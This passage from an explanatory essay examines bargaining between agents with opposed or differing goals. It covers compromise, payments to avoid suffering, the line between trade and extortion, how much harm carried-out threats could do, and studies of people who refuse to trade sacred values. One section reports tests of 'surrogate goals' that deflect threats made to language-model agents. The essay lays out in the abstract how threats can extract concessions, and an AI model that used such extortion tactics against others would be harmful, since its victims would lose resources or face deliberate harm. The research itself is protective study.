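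The definition can't apply to every mixture. If a partner gave nine-tenths of the weight to having more green objects and one-tenth to having fewer, it would make green objects, and the agent that wants more of them would benefit. But no mixture is better for both agents than a partner that does nothing.

Armstrong gives a more realistic example in which two agents both aim at human flourishing but define it differently, so one values lives that the other sees as full of suffering. He notes that such agents may have nothing to offer each other except to stop pursuing the goal the other opposes.

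### Exactly reversed goals

Suppose one agent's utility is the number of green objects, *U*, and another's is −*U*. Their utilities add up to zero in every outcome, so any change that benefits one hurts the other by the same amount. The same is true of their expected utilities in any gamble, if they agree on the odds.

Even avoiding a war can't benefit both agents, though it could benefit both the paperclip and thumbtack makers. If a war would leave 20 fewer green objects than peace would, the agent that wants fewer of them will prefer the war.

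Compromise is impossible only if one agent's utility is the exact negative of the other's, apart from the choice of units and zero point. Suppose a race with even odds will produce either 100 green objects or none. The first agent values each object equally, while the second agent's loss is the square of the number of objects, so its expected loss from the race is 5,000. If they agree on 55 objects instead, the second agent loses only 3,025, and the first gets 55 rather than an average of 50. Both gain, although they rank every certain outcome in opposite order.

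### A second thing to value

Agents with opposed goals can also bargain if they value something else. In a diagram by Tomasik, two parties disagree about one dimension and agree about another. The party that cares more about the shared dimension accepts a loss on the disputed one to compensate the other party.

For example, suppose a factory can make either 10 green objects or 8 paperclips. Its owner values each green object and each paperclip at 1. A second agent values each green object at −1 and each paperclip at 3.

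| | Value to the owner | Value to the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Factory makes green objects | 10 | −10 |
| Factory makes paperclips | 8 | 24 |
| Factory makes paperclips, and the second agent paints 5 of its own objects green | 13 | 19 |

The owner wouldn't switch to paperclips without compensation, but both agents prefer the last row to the first. Green objects work like money here, because each one transfers a unit of value from the second agent to the owner.

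Tomasik quotes a similar proposal that Toby Ord made in 2008 for real campaigns. Charities for and against gun control could cancel some of their spending and give the money to a cause that both support, such as aid to poor countries. If the two sides are equally effective and each cancels $1 million, the balance of the gun debate doesn't change and aid receives $2 million.

Tomasik hadn't heard of any organisation that arranges this, and he suggests several reasons. Each side may overrate its own effectiveness, and the less effective side may not want to admit that its dollars should count for less. The two sides' work may not cancel exactly, since Planned Parenthood, for instance, provides services to people as well as lobbying on abortion. Some donors may also give mainly to show which side they are on. Two parties with exactly opposite goals couldn't use the scheme, because neither would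 value any other cause.

### Paying for painless computation

Tomasik proposes paying others to switch to painless algorithms. Their learning programs have "suffering subroutines", parts that suffer as the program runs. He compares this suffering to pollution because it is a side effect. The proposal can work because the people being paid don't want the suffering for its own sake.

Suppose the standard method makes 100 paperclips and causes 100 units of suffering, while a painless method makes 97 paperclips. A suffering reducer offers the paperclip maker resources in exchange for using the painless method. Those resources could make 5 paperclips or prevent 20 units of suffering elsewhere. Both gain from the trade, because the paperclip maker ends up with 102 paperclips instead of 100, and the suffering reducer prevents 100 units of suffering instead of 20.

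The paperclip maker needs at least 3 paperclips' worth of resources to switch. The suffering reducer would give up to 25, because it could use that much to prevent 100 units of suffering elsewhere. If the paperclip maker also valued each unit of suffering as much as a paperclip, it would need at least 103, so the two could not make a deal.

Tomasik describes this as Coasean bargaining, after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient arrangement whoever holds the legal rights. If the suffering reducer had a right to forbid the painful method, the paperclip maker would offer at most 3 paperclips' worth for permission to use it, and the suffering reducer would demand at least 25. The paperclip maker would therefore still use the painless method, but would have 97 paperclips instead of 102.

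### When an offer becomes a threat

A paperclip maker that expects such payments has a reason to choose painful methods it would otherwise avoid. Suppose the painless method now makes 100 paperclips and the painful one makes 97. The maker could still threaten to use the painful method unless the suffering reducer gives it resources worth 5 paperclips.

| | Paperclips | Units of suffering |
|---|---|---|
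| **Painful method makes more paperclips** | | |
| No deal | 100 | 100 |
| Suffering reducer pays | 102 | 20 |
| **Painless method makes more paperclips** | | |
| No threat | 100 | 0 |
| Suffering reducer pays | 105 | 20 |
| Suffering reducer refuses, and the maker carries out the threat | 97 | 100 |

The second case meets the conditions for extortion in the forum post *Extortion and trade negotiations*. The threatener does best if the victim surrenders, and the victim would have preferred no threat. Carrying out the threat leaves both worse off than the default, which is what would have happened without the threat. In ordinary trade, someone who refuses a deal only returns to the default.

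Two agents with exactly reversed goals can't extort each other. Extortion, like compromise, requires an outcome that both sides want to avoid, but any outcome that is worse than the default for one of these agents is better for the other.

Once someone has made a credible threat, paying can look like an ordinary bargain. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob pays, Alice has $11,000 and he has $9,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. Both are better off if he pays than if she presses it, so the article treats the payoffs as equivalent to those of bargaining over gains from trade.

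Alice would gain a lot under a bargaining rule whose fallback is that the button gets pressed. The Nash solution, for example, would split the $10,500 that she and Bob save by not pressing it, leaving her with $14,750 and him with $5,250. If the fallback were instead that each keeps $10,000, Bob would owe her nothing.

People often disagree about the default. In the Cuban missile crisis, according to *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union assumed that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States did in Turkey. The post also describes a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. This is blackmail if he followed them, but perhaps not if they happened to walk into his shot. The case is harder to judge if he often works where such couples meet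 because he needs the extra income to stay in business.

*Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* contrasts extortion with brinksmanship, in which one side threatens to wreck a deal unless it gets better terms. The paperclip maker would be doing this if it refused to make nested pairs for fewer than 280 paperclips. According to the post, extortion is much more powerful because its default is different. If the deal over nested pairs collapsed, the staple maker could still expect 100 staples from racing, whereas extortion can leave a victim with less than it had before.

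One way to tell trade from extortion is by whether an agent would benefit from a reputation for never making concessions. In the first case in the table, a suffering reducer with that reputation would face 100 units of suffering instead of 20. In the second, it would face none, because the paperclip maker would have no reason to make the threat. But the suffering reducer may not know which method makes more paperclips, and the paperclip maker has a reason to lie about it.

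### How much threats could cost

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat threats as a serious reason to doubt that bargaining will lead to a good future. In their example, Bob cares a great deal about animals being mistreated and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. A person's goals can therefore be less fulfilled when there is someone to bargain with than when there is no one.

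The damage from carrying out threats depends on how heavily bad things weigh against good ones. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats. If good and bad weigh equally, the value of the future falls from 100 to 98, because one point of bad replaces one point of good. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, and the future is worse than nothing. In general, if bad things weigh *w* times as much as good ones, the future loses all its value when carrying out threats uses 1/(1 + *w*) of resources. This is half at equal weights, about 9 per cent when *w* is 10, and just under 1 per cent when *w* is 100.

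Bad things could carry extra weight because suffering matters more than happiness, or because suffering takes fewer resources to create. The total value of good things might also be limited, even though the harm from bad things is not. If one also counts the two separately, more good can't make up for the harm once the good has reached its limit.

Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion. Laws against blackmail and duress already forbid many threats, but not every threat to destroy something of value. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as a sign that it may be very hard to define which threats to forbid.

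They use the 1 per cent as an illustration and don't estimate how common such threats would be. They say they haven't looked into the problem closely, and that researchers publish little about it because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Their argument shows that a small number of threats could be disastrous on some moral views, but not that this is likely.

### Goals with a negative side

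Armstrong says a goal has a negative side if an agent with no causal connection to its holder can make things worse by the goal's standards. A pure paperclip count has no negative side, because the worst a distant agent can do is make no paperclips. The goal of having fewer green objects has one, because a distant agent can make more of them. So do the goals of maximising happiness minus suffering and of raising average happiness.

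Armstrong claims that only goals with a negative side are vulnerable to extortion, although any agent can end up with a bad trade deal. The claim is plausible for his agents, which never meet, but it doesn't hold for agents that can reach each other's property. Alice can extort Bob by threatening to destroy his money, even though it can't fall below zero, and someone could likewise threaten to melt a paperclip maximiser's paperclips. Extortion depends on whether the threatener can push the victim below its default, which may be far above zero.

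An agent is still much easier to extort if its goal counts some things as worse than nothing. A paperclip maker that expects 200 paperclips can't lose more than 200, and it can protect itself by guarding its metal. An agent that values happiness minus suffering might have 200 happy minds and face a threat to create 1,000 minds as unhappy as those are happy, a loss five times as large as everything it had. The threatener could create them anywhere, from its own resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise worry less about threats to destroy good things, because they think threats of harm generally give more leverage for the same resources.

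### Giving threats a harmless target

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests that an agent protect itself from threats by adding a "meaningless" goal to its existing ones. For example, Bob could bargain through an AI that cares as much about Alice burning her own money as about her mistreating animals. Alice could then threaten to burn money instead. She would be as likely to get what she wanted, but if the AI refused and she carried out the threat, no animal would suffer. In the example where bad things weigh 100 times as much as good ones, moving every threat to a harmless target would raise the future's value from −1 to 99.

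In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally severe threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in equally often to both. Simply telling the models to adopt the new goal worked poorly. Further training on examples worked best, with a three-step method close behind. In that method, a model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention the new goal.

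The three-step method had the fewest side effects. When money might be burned but no one had made a threat, it changed the models' responses by about 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for the trained models. But the models could only give in or refuse, while real victims have other options, such as limiting the damage.

The method also requires Alice to believe the AI cares about burned money. If it cares equally about both targets, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the AI slightly less willing to give in to threats against the original goal, although this could backfire if Alice ignored the harmless target. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides may not know how attractive each target is to the threatener, so it is hard to choose the right weight for the new goal.

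## People who refuse to trade sacred values

Researchers have offered deals to people who say that a piece of land or a right is not for sale. These people are the closest thing to a rigid maximiser that anyone can observe, since nobody can offer a deal to a paperclip maximiser and watch what it does.

In this research, a sacred value is one that a person refuses to give up for any material benefit. Researchers identify such people with a survey question that the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca devised in 1997. An Iranian version asks how respondents feel about Iran stopping its nuclear energy programme. They can answer that it definitely needs to happen, that they don't object, that it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or that it shouldn't happen "no matter how great the benefits are". Researchers count only those who choose the last answer as holding a sacred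 value.

### Paying for land and rights

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments within surveys of 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about, but some also refused to accept them in exchange for anything. These "moral absolutists" made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and around 80 per cent of the refugees.

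Each participant read a hypothetical two-state peace deal. A randomly chosen third read only the compromise, another third read it with an added benefit, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession from the other side.

| Participants | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises |
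| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Give up 99 per cent of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the refugees' right of return, but admit none | A life of peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the land |
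| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and settle only in Palestine | A life of peace and prosperity | Israel recognises the right of return symbolically |

The added benefits made participants who had not ruled out a price less hostile to the deals, as a bargaining theorist would expect, but made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. This happened in all three groups, whether the benefit was money or a promise of peace.

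Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Anger and disgust fell in all three groups, and support for violence fell among settlers and refugees, although the drop in the settlers' average was only borderline significant. The odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack roughly halved. The concessions didn't make participants more confident that anyone would carry out the deal, so the softer response probably wasn't due to greater trust.

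These results concern anger and support for violence, so they don't show that an absolutist would have signed any of the deals. The experiments also didn't vary the size of a payment. A billion dollars a year is about $140 per Israeli, and a small payment may be more insulting than a very large one.

### Iran and Indonesia

Much of the later evidence for this backfire effect comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes Indonesian students at religious schools who became less willing to compromise over Islamic law when Ginges and Atran offered a material incentive. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) found that adding money to a deal to end Iran's nuclear programme increased disapproval among people who held the programme sacred. That study was small and didn't distinguish nuclear energy from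 nuclear weapons.

A larger study, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010), asked 1,418 Iranians about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy. Some participants read that Iran would also receive $40 billion, and others that it would face more sanctions if it refused. Responses to the payment and the threat didn't differ significantly, so the researchers pooled them. Among the 14 per cent who held the programme sacred, these additions lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger that participants expected from other Iranians.

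A parallel experiment with 579 people found no backfire over nuclear weapons. This is the closest result here to a failed replication, but only 75 participants treated the weapons as a sacred value, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The difference between the energy and weapons results was not statistically significant. Both experiments recruited participants online, mostly educated men, so the percentages may not hold for Iran as a whole.

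A separate study, *Contested Ground* (Manekin, Grossman and Mitts, 2018), found that many Jewish Israelis, including voters for centrist parties, are attached to the West Bank for intangible reasons. This supports the idea that land can matter for more than its material worth, but it is a different finding from the backfire effect.

Some psychologists call such values "pseudo-sacred", because people in laboratory studies will trade them if the stakes are high enough, such as saving many lives. People who expect to bargain also have a reason to claim that they will never trade. Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, replies that his group has offered people real money to anonymously write "I don't believe in God" on a piece of paper and then burn it, and some refused. He also points to fighters in Iraq who put their cause ahead of their families, and whose casualties and time at the front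 suggest that they meant it.

### Victoria and Paul

People with strong moral views sometimes see a bargain as a moral improvement. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria, a vegetarian, wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. She roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost, and Paul secures several hundred dollars a year for a cause he values by changing his diet.

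Neither side in a trade has to change their mind about what matters or do something they consider forbidden. For Ord, the main limit that moral rules place on trade is that people can't offer to break them. A person who thinks lying is always wrong can't offer to lie, but can still offer money, votes or a change of diet. Ord adds that a strict rule against breaking promises could even help a person trade, because others would have more reason to trust them.

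Moral trade also needs what Ord calls counterfactual trust. Even if Victoria can check that Paul has given up meat, she also has to believe that he wouldn't have done so without the deal. A contract can't settle this, and Paul himself may not know whether he would have. Ord thinks the problem is smallest when the deal is short and the parties are friends.

### Cancelling political donations

In the draft paper *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc tested Americans' willingness to make such deals in two surveys before the 2024 presidential election. The first asked 2,244 people to imagine that they had $100 to give to a political cause and that somebody called Taylor had $100 for the opposite cause. It then asked whether they would give their money to a charity instead, such as a children's hospital, if Taylor agreed to do the same.

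86.2 per cent agreed when the causes were Democratic and Republican, and 73 per cent agreed when they were for and against abortion rights. In the second survey, 2,139 Democrats and Republicans answered a similar question in the last days of the campaign, with public parks as the shared cause, and 83 per cent agreed. Agreement was 88 per cent among moderate partisans and 78 per cent among strong ones.

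Pelc models the second deal with a utility function. If *D* is what the respondent gives to their own party, *E* is what the opponent gives to the other party, and the rest of their combined $200 goes to parks, the respondent's utility is

U = γD − γE + α(200 − D − E)

Here γ is the strength of the respondent's partisanship and α is the value of a dollar spent on parks. If both give to their parties, the donations cancel and U is 0. If both give to parks, U is 200α. A moderate and a fanatic therefore gain the same amount from the deal, as long as both sides keep to it. If the opponent cheats, the respondent gets 100α − 100γ, which is worse for a fanatic.

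Distrust could explain why strong partisans were less willing. It was also the most common worry in the first survey, where 305 of the 1,122 people given the party version chose it as their main concern. Only 44 said they would be betraying their beliefs, compared with 140 of the 1,122 people given the abortion version. The abortion figure is some sign of a sacred value, although the survey didn't ask whether anyone would refuse whatever they were offered.

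Pelc expected people to be keener on a deal when their opponent was strongly committed, and suggests that dislike of such opponents cancelled this effect. But the respondent's utility function doesn't include the opponent's commitment, so it gives no reason to expect the effect.

All of these respondents were giving away imaginary money, which made it easy to say yes to a children's hospital. There is much less evidence of actual trades. In the American elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let thousands of people offer to swap votes. For example, a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader while a Nader supporter in a swing state voted for Gore. A website called RePledge planned to cancel opposing political donations in 2012 and send the money to charity, but it never completed a trade. Ord presumes that unresolved legal questions stopped it after the Federal Election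 Commission split 3–3, but Pelc writes that the commission approved the plan and that the money ran out.

### A rule about exchanges

The absolutists in Ginges and colleagues' experiments were rigid in a different way from a maximiser, which accepts any trade that yields more of its good. A maximiser of holy land would give up one hectare to get two. It would also refuse to trade land for money that it couldn't turn back into land, so refusing money doesn't by itself distinguish the absolutists from a maximiser.

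Some people become more opposed to a deal when money is added to it, which sets them apart from a land maximiser. A land maximiser would find a withdrawal with a billion dollars a year at least as good as the same withdrawal without it, because it could leave the money unspent. The payment could make it like the deal less only by carrying bad news, such as a hint that the deal was a trick. Dehghani and colleagues checked for this in Iran by asking participants how misleading the deal seemed, and adjusting for the answers didn't change their results.

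The absolutists therefore seem to follow a rule about which exchanges are permitted. A clearer test would be to offer them more of the sacred good in return for giving up some of it. Suppose that giving up one shrine would save two others from destruction. A shrine maximiser would accept, while a person with a rule against giving up any shrine would refuse and end up with fewer shrines. None of the deals in the table is of this kind.

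A paperclip maximiser has no rule against trading what it values. It will cooperate with anyone who offers it enough paperclips, and the offer won't offend it. Evidence that some people refuse to trade their sacred values is therefore a poor reason to think that a maximiser would refuse a deal.

### Strict priority between goods

A simple formal model of a value that has no price is strict priority, also called lexical priority because it works like alphabetical order. Let *x* be hectares of holy land and *y* be billions of dollars. An agent that gives land strict priority prefers (*x*, *y*) to (*x*′, *y*′) if

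x > x′, or x = x′ and y > y′

It would rather have 100 hectares and no money than 99 hectares and $1,000 billion. Money only breaks ties.

If land and money can come in any amount, no utility function can represent this ranking with a single number for each outcome. Each amount of land would need its own interval on the number line, to leave room for different amounts of money. The intervals could not overlap, so each would have to contain a different fraction. That is impossible, because there are more possible amounts of land than fractions.

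With limited stakes, an ordinary utility function can reproduce a strict priority for land over money. If land comes only in whole hectares and nobody can ever offer more than $1,000 billion, then 1,001*x* + *y* gives exactly the same ranking, where *x* is hectares of land and *y* is billions of dollars. An agent with this function has a price for land, though no one can afford it. It refuses the same risk-free deals as an agent with strict priority, so those refusals can't distinguish the two, which makes the dispute over pseudo-sacred values hard to settle.

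Small risks could distinguish an agent that puts a very high price on land from one that gives land strict priority. Suppose someone offers each agent $2 billion to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a hectare. The agent with the very high price accepts, because it expects to lose about 1 unit of utility and gain 2. The agent with strict priority, if it looks first at the expected amount of land, refuses this and any other sum.

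An agent that gives one good strict priority over another can still compromise. Suppose two agents each have 50 hectares and $50 million. One puts land first, and the other wants only money and values a hectare at half a million dollars. If the first buys all the second's land for $50 million, it doubles its land, and the second's holdings rise in value from $75 million to $100 million. But if both put the same land first, neither will sell a hectare at any price, and their frontier is straight, like that of the two metal maximisers.

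Strict priority alone can't explain the experiments either. The settlers would lose the same land with or without the American payment, so an agent with strict priority would slightly prefer to be paid. To reproduce the backfire, the model needs another term that treats selling the land as bad in itself and ranks avoiding the sale above money. It also needs a term for the other side's acknowledgement or sacrifice, since most of the symbolic concessions changed neither land nor money. Ginges and colleagues accept that sacred values don't have infinite value and that people can weigh one against another. The symbolic deals are closer to Ord's moral trade than the cash offers are, because each side gives up something morally important.

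### Shared products and chosen charities

None of these studies can show whether two linear goals have a shared product, because that depends on the relative yields of the possible designs. For example, a settler's anger at a payment is not evidence of how much metal a staple and a paperclip could share.

The children's hospital in Pelc's first survey was a shared good, which he found by searching a large American social survey for causes on which opinion had little to do with political party. The high rates of agreement suggest that people will accept a shared good when somebody presents them with one, but don't show how often two sets of values have a good in common.

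Pelc also considers people who each care about a single issue. A vegetarian could give up proprietary software for a year if an open-source campaigner gave up meat. He argues that a whole population of such people could do as well through trade as if they all agreed on one issue, as long as nothing hinders trade and their issues don't overlap. The vegetarian can change software without eating more meat, but two maximisers that need the same metal have overlapping goals.
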